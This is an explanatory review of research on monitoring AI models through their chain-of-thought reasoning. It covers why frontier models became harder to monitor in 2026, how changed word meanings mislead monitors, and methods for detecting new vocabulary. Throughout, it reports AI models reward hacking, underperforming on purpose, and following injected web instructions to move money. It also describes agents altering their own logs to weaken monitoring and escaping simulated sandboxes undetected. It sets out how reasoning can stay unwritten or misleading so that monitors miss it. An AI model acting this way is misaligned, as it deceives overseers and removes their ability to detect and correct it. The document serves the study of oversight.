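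Sullivan and Koller think these findings differ from their own because the tasks differ in how new they are to the model. If a model can succeed with abilities it already has, training will probably find a good solution nearby, but if the task requires new behaviour, even the closest good solution may be far away. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models that handle both images and text on a series of recent, unfamiliar tasks, and found that reinforcement learning caused serious loss of earlier skills. They argue that earlier studies made the problem look milder by using older or narrower tasks. But they measured lost skills, and a model can lose a skill without its language becoming any stranger.

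The reason for this closeness is also disputed. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes experiments in which a strong model taught a weaker one. The researchers separately varied whose text the weaker model learned from and how large its training steps were. Step size largely determined how much the weaker model forgot. If this also holds for reinforcement learning on right answers, a model's learning from its own attempts may do less to keep it near human language than *RL's Razor* suggests, and the developer's choice of step size may do more.

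## Does a changed vocabulary weaken monitoring?

A changed vocabulary can weaken monitoring, because a monitor may interpret a word in its usual sense when the model is using it differently. Monitoring can also fail when a model never writes down the reasoning that matters, or writes something misleading. Frontier models became harder to monitor during 2026, and the published evidence suggests that unwritten reasoning was the main cause.

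### Why reading the reasoning is useful and fragile

The standard case for monitoring chains of thought comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by some forty researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't score the reasoning text, so it puts little pressure on a model to make that text look good. The text may therefore reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its replies. Models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing those things. One agent that followed instructions planted on a web page wrote that it was transferring money "because the website instructed me to".

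A monitor that finds such a sentence can block the action or pass it to a person. Actions alone often reveal less about motive. For example, when a model underperforms on purpose, its wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

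Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful reasoning in the text. The first is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. The second is that on hard enough tasks they have to, because of how a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, passes information along. Each token goes through a stack of layers from bottom to top. A layer can use results from lower layers, including those at earlier tokens, but not from higher ones. To bring a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it.

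Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. If every step depends on the one before, the model can take about 100 steps before it must write something down. With 1,000 written tokens, it could take up to 100,000 steps. Filler tokens don't remove the 100-step limit, because they carry no result back to the first layer.

This argument shows that a long calculation has to pass through the text, but not that anyone can read it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle give its tokens new meanings that nobody can decode, which would defeat most monitoring. They think this is unlikely by default, because models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do. But they warn that much more training on outcomes alone could weaken that tendency. Other threats to monitoring include training that shapes the reasoning text directly and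 new designs that let models reason more internally.

Even a readable trace may leave out the incriminating part. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compares this to someone planning a revolution who knows the secret police will read their notebook, and who can still use it for train times and the price of eggs while leaving out the plot. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) provides some experimental support. In models of up to 31 billion parameters, monitoring sometimes failed on tasks that the models couldn't do without written reasoning. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour, so the failure rate for dangerous behaviour could be higher or lower.

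Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require much reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But some dangerous actions may take little thought, and their number will grow as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

### Misread words, unwritten reasoning and misleading text

Suppose a coding agent disables a test so that its faulty program appears to pass. The invented traces below show three ways a monitor could miss this.

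| Failure | What the trace contains | What would help the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Misread words | "Marinade the test, then submit", from a model that regularly uses "marinade" for disabling something | Learning how the model uses the word |
| Unwritten reasoning | "Submit", with nothing about the test | Evidence from the agent's actions or internal states |
| Misleading text | "The test has a bug, so I'll correct it", when the model has found no bug | Evidence that contradicts the explanation |

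A changed vocabulary causes only misread words. The distinction is important because better reading can solve this problem but can't recover what a model never wrote. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes a related point in terms of information. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning trace and B the behaviour that a monitor wants to predict. The most that the trace can add is

I(B; Z | X) = H(B | X) − H(B | X, Z),

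where H measures uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the behaviour for someone who has seen only the prompt, and the second is what remains after reading the trace as well. If the two are equal, the trace adds nothing, and no monitor can gain from reading it.

Replacing one name with another takes no information away from a monitor that learns the new name, provided the new name has no other use. For example, a model might write "watchers" everywhere it would have written "grader", and nowhere else. Some information can be lost if one word takes on several meanings, as when "watchers" refers to both the guards in a story and the program that scores the model. The surrounding words can often show which meaning is intended.

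Misread words and misleading text are harder to tell apart in practice. GPT-6 Astra sometimes presented a workaround in a coding task as "modularisation". A monitor could learn to treat that word as a warning sign if Astra regularly used it for workarounds, but the word would be of little use to the monitor if Astra used it just as often for honest reorganisation of code.

Unwritten reasoning can make a vocabulary problem worse, because unfamiliar words are harder to interpret in shorter traces. A monitor can usually work out an odd word from a full paragraph, but a trace such as "Watchers. Keep it simple." provides very little context.

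### Familiar words are a greater risk than gibberish

A monitor may be unable to interpret o3's "vantage illusions parted", but it can at least flag the phrase as unintelligible. The developer then knows that something needs attention and can hold back the action, send the trace to a stronger monitor, or have the model try again. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when another attempt takes few resources. This response takes far more resources if a large share of traces contain gibberish, and it doesn't reveal what the gibberish meant.

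A monitor can easily miss a new sense of a familiar word. If it takes "aggregator" to mean a program that collects data, the sentence will usually still make sense, and the monitor won't question it. Captions in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game could also look ordinary. "Mike has a hat" was true and grammatical, but the trained listener got information from it that people couldn't infer.

Measures of readability can miss this too. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators of how well chain-of-thought monitoring works, including one that tracks whether the text is drifting away from human language. They first proposed measuring this drift by the share of reasoning tokens that are in human language, but "the aggregator may check this" would get a perfect score. They now recommend scoring how easily a person can follow the reasoning, which is better at detecting fragments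 and dense notation. However, a reader who misunderstands "aggregator" may still find the sentence easy to follow.

So familiar words with new senses are the more serious problem in each case, because the error stays hidden. But they don't necessarily cause more missed misconduct overall, since many new senses are harmless or close enough to the old ones that a monitor still reaches the right conclusion. For example, a monitor that takes "Redwood" to mean Redwood Research will still recognise that the model is treating its situation as a safety test.

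### What a word list would miss

A changed vocabulary could cause a simple monitor to miss many relevant reasoning traces. Suppose 50 traces discuss the program that grades the model, and the model calls it the "grader" in 30 of them and "watchers" in the other 20. A monitor that searches for "grader" would find 30 of the 50, or 60%.

The mistake could also create a false trend. If an earlier version of the model discussed the grader just as often but always called it the "grader", the monitor would have found all 50 traces. The count would fall by 40% between versions, and the developer might conclude that the model had become less concerned with grading when only its wording had changed.

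Adding "watchers" to the list can cause false alarms. If 30 of the other 950 traces use the word for guards, birdwatchers or people at a match, the longer list finds all 50 relevant traces but also flags these 30.

A language model used as a monitor could read the whole sentence and the task. If the trace reads "watchers might run hidden tests, so don't hard-code the answer", the reference to tests makes the meaning of "watchers" fairly clear. For the last row of the table, we assume that such a monitor recognises 18 of the 20 relevant uses of "watchers" and wrongly flags two of the 30 irrelevant ones.

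| Monitor | Relevant traces found | Irrelevant traces flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for "grader" | 30 of 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Searches for "grader" and "watchers" | 50 of 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Language model with context | 48 of 50 | 2 | 96% |

Context helps a monitor interpret a changed word most when the other important words are unchanged and the rest of the sentence is ordinary English. It helps much less in a very short trace, or when several key words have changed. A monitor that sees one trace at a time may also be unable to check its guess against other uses of the same word.

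Someone who monitors a model by counting suspicious words can mistake a rise in reward hacking (getting reward by cheating) for a decline. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training affected the reasoning text directly. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent.

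Much of this drop could come from reasoning the model didn't write down, since the share of hacks it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But that doesn't seem to explain all of it. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, from 88.8 to about 80 (1.26 × 63.6) per 100 original hacks. The rest of the drop might mean that the model mentioned each hack more briefly or used words missing from Google's list. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and Google may have counted hacks and words in ways that make the comparison inexact.

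### How researchers measure monitorability

A more general test is whether a monitor can predict what a model did. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed a set of these tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the work and defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict "properties of interest about an agent's behavior". The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it even if the model stays the same.

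The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and they follow three basic designs:

- In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. If the model's behaviour changes, the monitor has to find evidence in the trace that the hint was the reason.
- A process evaluation uses problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
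- In an outcome-property evaluation, researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it.

Guan and colleagues score the monitor with a measure called g-mean². The g-mean is a standard score for classifiers, and its square is

g-mean² = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases cleared).

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work has a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that flags half of all traces at random scores 0.25. Simple accuracy is less informative when misconduct is rare. If a model cheats in 1% of its traces, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate but has a g-mean² of zero.

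The score shows how often monitoring fails but not why. If unfamiliar words cause the monitor in the example to catch only 60% of cheating, its score falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The score would fall by the same amount if the model no longer mentioned a quarter of the cheating that the monitor used to catch. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the monitor a list of the model's unusual terms and having it reread the same traces. A higher score would suggest that the monitor had misread those terms.

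In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for the score, along with a correction for the intervention evaluations. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the correction makes the estimates less sensitive to test items where random variation obscures the effect of the intervention. Outside researchers can now run many of the tests on models whose reasoning they can read.

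### The results from 2025 were fairly reassuring

In OpenAI's first results, most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and final answers in almost every setting. Longer reasoning also tended to be easier to monitor. However, scores were very low on a test of whether monitors could detect reasoning about flattering or agreeing with the user.

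OpenAI tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. If words with new meanings had seriously misled the monitors as training went on, monitorability should have fallen. The lack of a decline is evidence against a large vocabulary effect at that scale, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Models often write more as they learn to reason, and the extra text could have made up for some misread words. Two runs at one company are also too few to show what happens in general.

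At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger model that reasoned briefly. A developer could therefore choose the smaller model and accept a "monitorability tax", OpenAI's term for the higher computing costs and perhaps slightly worse performance. The larger model was probably harder to monitor because it can do more internally for each token it writes, so less of its reasoning reaches the text. This would happen even if both models used every word in its dictionary sense.

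More capable monitors generally did better on the same traces from GPT-5 Thinking, so weaker monitors had missed some evidence that was in the text. They may have misunderstood particular words, or they may have been worse at drawing conclusions from words they understood.

The researchers also found that follow-up questions helped. After a model had answered, they asked something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and let the monitor read the reasoning that followed, which helped much more than reading only the model's reply. A follow-up question could also prompt a model to restate an unclear passage in ordinary words, although o3 tried and failed to decode its own "marinade parted illusions overshadow", which suggests that this won't always work.

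### Why GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra. Most of the decline came from short or empty traces, in which the model left some or all of its reasoning unwritten.

OpenAI compared monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitors that read only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models. OpenAI uses monitors that read both when people use Astra, so it still has the actions as evidence even though the reasoning traces are weaker. Weaker traces are a greater problem for detecting misconduct that hardly shows in actions, such as deliberate underperformance.

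The decline was also uneven. Monitorability stayed nearly perfect in some tests, and according to the commentary, the drop was concentrated in tests involving destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. A general change in vocabulary should have made harmless tasks harder to monitor as well. Words for oversight and cheating might still have drifted while words for algebra stayed the same, but shorter traces explain most of the decline without any such drift.

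OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to greater intelligence, and says that neither changes to the model's design nor direct training pressure on its reasoning text caused it. The commentary questions this explanation because the drop was much larger than earlier trends suggested. It lists recurrent depth, which means running some layers several times before writing the next token, as one possible cause. Astra reportedly uses this to a small extent. In the earlier example of a model with 100 layers, running half of them twice would allow about 150 dependent steps between written tokens instead of 100. This weakens the argument that hard reasoning must appear in the text, though it doesn't directly affect what the words mean.

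Davies and Bearman quote a similar assessment from Google, which found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although its reasoning was "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". If Google's assessment is accurate, strange vocabulary can't be the main reason Argon was harder to monitor.

The notation Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used for a card puzzle was among the least readable reasoning that any developer has published. Yet in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was generally worse at hiding its intentions than the earlier Mythos Preview, so strange notation evidently does not by itself make a model better at evading monitoring.

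### OpenAI's explanation in November 2026

In November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of the decline at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They studied two abilities that can make a model harder to monitor. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning. The other, called controllability, is following instructions about what its reasoning text should contain.

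Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model became better at predicting text. Researchers measure that skill with perplexity. If the model gives the i-th token of a text the probability p<sub>i</sub>, its perplexity over N tokens is

exp( −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub> ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as someone choosing blindly among four options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A plausible reason for the link is that human authors often skip steps. To predict the result of a calculation the author did not write out, a model has to do some of the calculation internally.

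draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that base models with lower perplexity lead to models that can do more without written reasoning. Correlation across models doesn't prove that one causes the other, since developers change many things at once. But if the link is causal, recent progress makes it more important. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

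None of this requires a new vocabulary. A base model with lower perplexity predicts human writing better, so it should know the ordinary uses of words at least as well as its predecessors. Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's design improved unwritten reasoning, which also has nothing to do with what the words mean.

Controllability is harder to classify. A model with more control over its reasoning text could leave something out, write something misleading, or use different words. OpenAI's tests of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long found a large increase:

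| Model | Traces that followed the instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures show that Astra can change what it writes when asked, but not that it does so on its own. Some recent models can keep evidence of misconduct out of their reasoning text, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in unrelated text.

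The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability is unclear. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their reasoning and that control quickly decreased with more training after the base-model stage. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models can increase control. The results may differ because the studies used different models or training methods. Controllability measures how a model responds to instructions, while semantic drift happens without instructions. A model could use "watchers" in a new sense in every trace and still be unable to avoid the word on request.

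Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Their clearest explanation is that such models can leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Neither measure counts misread words, so the study can't rule out an effect from vocabulary.

### The UK's findings in December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models before their release, defines monitorability more broadly than OpenAI does. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from all the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. That evidence includes actions and outputs as well as reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties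 that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May.

The largest change was again in unwritten reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best of the earlier models managed problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because AISI had warned that an earlier estimate for Astra might be too high, as similar problems could have appeared in its training data.

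This means Astra may be able to work through a moderately difficult plan without leaving any text for a monitor to read, in which case even a complete dictionary of its vocabulary would not help.

AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues measured the same ability, which concerns what a model includes in its text more than whether a reader can understand it.

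Another test used a monitor that read only a model's actions. Researchers instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Neither vocabulary nor missing reasoning can explain the decline in detection, because the monitor never read any reasoning.

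Some of the most relevant evidence on vocabulary comes from easily understood traces, which show that recent models can still reason about oversight in plain language. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote, in terms any monitor could recognise, that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter their own logs and weaken monitoring of OpenAI's internal work, and their reasoning about this remained transparent. These cases can't show how often monitors misread other traces, since a misread trace is less likely to be published as an example.

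AISI considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the sandbox escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

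## How can new words and new meanings be detected?

A word whose meaning has changed can still be useful to a monitor if somebody notices the change and works out the new meaning. Counting words is the easiest way to start, and it finds the most obvious oddities. Detecting a new meaning for a familiar word usually takes more work, such as comparing the contexts it appears in at different points in training, asking the model for a definition, or examining the model's internal states.

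### Counting unusual words

The simplest method compares how often each word occurs in reasoning traces and in a reference corpus, a large collection of ordinary text. The table below uses invented counts, for traces totalling 2 million words and a reference corpus of 100 million.

| Word | Count in traces | Count in reference | Ratio of rates | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disclaim | 400 | 200 | 100 | 67 |
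| integer | 1,200 | 600 | 100 | 86 |
| blorp | 3 | 1 | 150 | 2.5 |
| aggregator | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

"Disclaim" occurs 200 times per million words in the traces and twice per million in the reference corpus, so its ratio is 100. "Blorp" has an even higher ratio, although it occurs only three times in the traces and may be a slip. The last column corrects for this by adding 1 to both rates, measured per million words:

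corrected ratio = (rate in traces + 1) / (rate in reference + 1).

For "disclaim" this gives 201/3 = 67, while "blorp" drops to 2.5. The correction also avoids division by zero when a word never occurs in the reference corpus. However, it lowers the ranking of genuine coinages such as "autop-run", so it helps to keep a separate list of strings absent from the reference corpus.

"Integer" scores highest only because these traces are about mathematics. A reference corpus on the same subject would remove most such false alarms. Counting how many different traces contain a word also helps, since a few traces stuck in loops could produce all 400 uses of "disclaim".

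The method's main weakness is that it can miss a new meaning of an existing word. For example, "aggregator" is equally common in both collections, so its ratio is 1 whatever it means in the traces. OpenAI's researchers found o3's unusual use of the word only by reading the traces.

Word counts from a model's earlier checkpoints can show when it started using a word. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they recheck a step. In most of the models traced, the word came from training data used before reinforcement learning, often text that contained worked reasoning, although many accounts credit reinforcement learning with teaching the habit. In 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models without the word, it stayed almost absent, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points.

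Reinforcement learning could still make a model use a word it already had more often. In the open model OLMo-3, "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 uses per 1,000 tokens under one training recipe, but did not increase under another recipe from the same starting point. The counts also depend on how researchers sample the text, so only counts made with the same settings are comparable. With less randomness in token choice, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint produced "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens.

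### Comparing a word's contexts

Linguists who study changes in meaning often rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning shows in the contexts where people use it. For example, "mouse" began to appear near "click" and "keyboard" when it gained its computing sense. The same approach works for a model's checkpoints:

1. Researchers collect uses of a word from two checkpoints, with the surrounding text.
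2. A separate language model, the same one for both checkpoints, turns each use into a list of numbers. Similar contexts get similar lists.
3. A program sorts the uses into groups with similar lists.
4. The researchers compare the share of uses in each group at the two checkpoints.

Kou and colleagues borrowed this method from research on human texts and applied it to "wait". They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares at the two checkpoints and M is their average, it equals

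½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL is the divergence that Sullivan and Koller used to define language drift. The result is zero if the shares are identical and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, with natural logarithms. As an invented example, suppose 10% of the uses of "aggregator" concern oversight at an early checkpoint and 60% do at a late one, while the rest concern data collection. The divergence is then about 0.15.

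Some divergence appears by chance, so the researchers also compared two halves of the starting model's uses and got 0.002. The divergence between the starting OLMo-3 model and the last checkpoint of the recipe that made "wait" more frequent was 0.05. It stayed at chance level in another version of OLMo-3, where reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning.

A change in the contexts where a word appears doesn't show what the word now signals. To find out what "wait" signals, Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some correct and some with a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

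| Checkpoint | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

They summarised how well the word separates errors from correct work as

d′ = z(rate after errors) − z(rate after correct steps),

where z converts each percentage into a position on the bell curve. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The researchers had expected the word to lose its link with errors, but the link became stronger. "Wait" also became more common after correct steps, so a monitor that treats every "wait" as a sign of trouble would raise more false alarms on the later checkpoint.

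A similar experiment could test what o3 means by "watchers". Researchers could give each checkpoint pairs of tasks that differ only in whether an outside grader is present, and measure how much the grader's presence affects the use of the word. This would be better evidence of meaning than the word's contexts alone, which also change when a model simply writes more about graders.

A new sense can also leave a word's contexts almost unchanged, as with "Mike has a hat" in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game. And the method needs many examples, but few words of interest are as common in reasoning traces as "wait."

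### Can another model tell whether a trace is readable?

A language model can rate far more traces than people can read. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces for legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow and in the language of the prompt). To check the rater, they damaged good traces, for example by putting them into a simple code, replacing words with nonsense, or imitating the odd style of published traces. The damaged traces scored at most about half the maximum. Real traces from five 2025 models, taken from hard questions the models had answered correctly, averaged between 97% and 100% of the maximum.

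The same rater separately scored coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer. Together, the two scores help distinguish unfamiliar vocabulary from unwritten reasoning. A complete argument in strange words should score low on legibility and high on coverage, while a clear trace with missing steps should score the reverse.

A high legibility score can't rule out that a word such as "aggregator" has been misread. Emmons and colleagues checked the rater using damage that was much more obvious than a familiar word in a new sense. Other kinds of judgement can go wrong too. In a small audit by Kou and colleagues, one model judge's labels showed OLMo-3's rate of self-correction falling from 26.0% to 12.9% after reinforcement learning, while human experts' labels for the same sentences showed it rising from 1.3% to 15.9%.

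Even a reader who understands every word may not know which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model finish the same solution many times from different points and measured how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence about a possible error in the setup made no difference, but a very similar sentence about the coordinates of a point raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable models used as judges were better than a simple baseline at finding such steps, but fell well short of what was possible. Researchers could use the same resampling method to measure the effect of an odd phrase.

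A reader from the same model family may also miss a new meaning. Related models may have learned from similar text, so a word with a new sense in one may have the same sense in the other, and the reader wouldn't flag it. Emmons and colleagues repeated their ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got similar results, but this is a weak check because both raters are Gemini models.

Sullivan and Koller used readers from three model families in their partial-trace test because they thought it very unlikely that all three had drifted in the same way. This is sensible, but model families are not fully independent. Kou and colleagues report that a Qwen model that almost never wrote "wait" used it regularly after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Other vocabulary could spread this way too.

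### Paraphrasing a trace

A paraphrase test checks whether a model depends on the exact wording of its trace. Another model rewrites the trace in different words, and the original model answers from the rewritten version. An accurate paraphrase should work about as well as the original if the model uses words in their ordinary senses, but it is likely to lose any private sense the model relies on.

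Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned this into a score. Let p be the probability of the model's answer after the original trace and p′ its probability after the paraphrase. The score is

(ln p′ − ln p) / −(ln p′ + ln p).

The score is near zero if paraphrasing makes little difference and approaches −1 if it makes the answer very unlikely. A fall in the answer's probability from 90% to 30% gives −0.84, but a fall from 99% to 90% gives almost the same score, −0.83. This is because the formula compares the logarithms of the probabilities, and near certainty a small fall in probability changes the logarithm by a large proportion. The raw probabilities are therefore worth reporting too.

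To test the score, Liu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-3 to reason in a fixed code, with substitutes for numbers and important words. Paraphrasing hurt these models more than it hurt a normally trained version, so the score could detect the code. But the signal was clearest at early checkpoints and tended to fade later, which is a serious drawback for a warning system. The models also learned their code from deliberate examples, and natural drift may be less regular than that code.

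A drop in performance after rewording doesn't prove that a model has private meanings. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that rewording can moderately reduce performance in models not trained to handle it. A fair test would therefore compare the drop with that of an earlier checkpoint or a model known to reason in ordinary language.

A good score can also mislead, because a fluent paraphrase may be wrong. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "The aggregator may check this, so I'll leave the test alone", where "aggregator" means whoever grades the model. A paraphraser might write "The data-collection program could verify this, so I won't change the test." The model may still give the same answer, since the paraphrase preserves the meaning of the second half of the sentence. The test would show that the answer doesn't depend on the word "aggregator", but a monitor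 reading the paraphrase would miss the model's reasoning about oversight.

The paraphraser can also do some of the reasoning itself. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 machine paraphrases of questions, 13 of which no longer contained the same numbers as the original. One question said that someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two. A paraphrase could shorten this to "the remaining 3", which does the subtraction. If a paraphraser did this to a reasoning trace, it would make an incomplete argument look clearer and more complete than it was.

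### Asking the model to define its terms

A model may be able to explain an odd word, but its explanation needs testing. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) studied such explanations using neologisms, or new words, that the researchers had created themselves, so they knew each word's intended effect.

As in textual inversion for image generators, the researchers trained only the embedding of a new token, here in Google's language model Gemma-3-4B. Each training example contained a question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", one reply that showed the intended behaviour, such as flattery or brevity, and one ordinary reply. Training looked for the embedding E that minimises the average loss:

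min<sub>E</sub> 𝔼[L(x, y⁺, y⁻)].

Here x is the request, y⁺ the intended reply and y⁻ the ordinary one. The loss L falls as the intended reply becomes more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary one. Training each word took 2,100 examples, made from 700 questions.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although the training had included no definitions. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared them to "a digital shrug". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into new prompts in place of the word and measured the effect. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is

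(result − normal behaviour) / (training examples − normal behaviour),

so 100% means that the description changed Gemma's behaviour as much as the training examples demonstrated.

| Intended behaviour | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
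| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven behaviours tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions usually worked well, but Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write them by combining Gemma's answers to a twelve-question questionnaire into a single prompt. Plug-in evaluation is also limited because a description can produce the measured behaviour without giving the exact meaning. The description for wrong answers, which scored 127%, suggested replying with a random word or string of characters. Such a reply would certainly be wrong, but not necessarily in the same way as the training examples.

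The same check revealed what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that affect models similarly. In an early experiment, Gemma offered the seemingly mistaken synonym "lack" for a word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the research, explicitly requesting a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone.

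People can see some connection between "lack" and brevity, since a short answer lacks detail, but few would guess that the word works as an instruction to be brief. The transfer to Gemini is also a reason for caution about using a model to read traces from another model in the same family. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, and a Gemini reader might find nothing strange in a Gemma trace that used "lack" for brevity.

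Applying this to words such as "watchers" would be harder because there would be no training examples to show the intended meaning. A researcher could still ask the model for a definition, replace the word with that definition in new traces, and see whether the model continues in the same way. Gemma also could only read its new words, not write them, so the experiment does not show that models can explain words they produce themselves, and o3 failed to explain its own.

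### Do people need new words for machine concepts?

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should deliberately create words for machine concepts, because familiar words can hide differences in how people and machines divide up the world. For example, researchers once found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity roughly matched whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", with M for machine, would remind them that it might differ from human sentiment. A good new word would also be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful in many situations.

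Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may already be able to describe any machine concept with a long enough phrase, but they argue that long descriptions are awkward to use and combine. Without the word "house", for example, it would be harder to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also answer the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts, arguing that superhuman systems are likely to develop more unfamiliar ones. Researchers have already taught top chess players some unfamiliar strategic concepts from the program AlphaZero.

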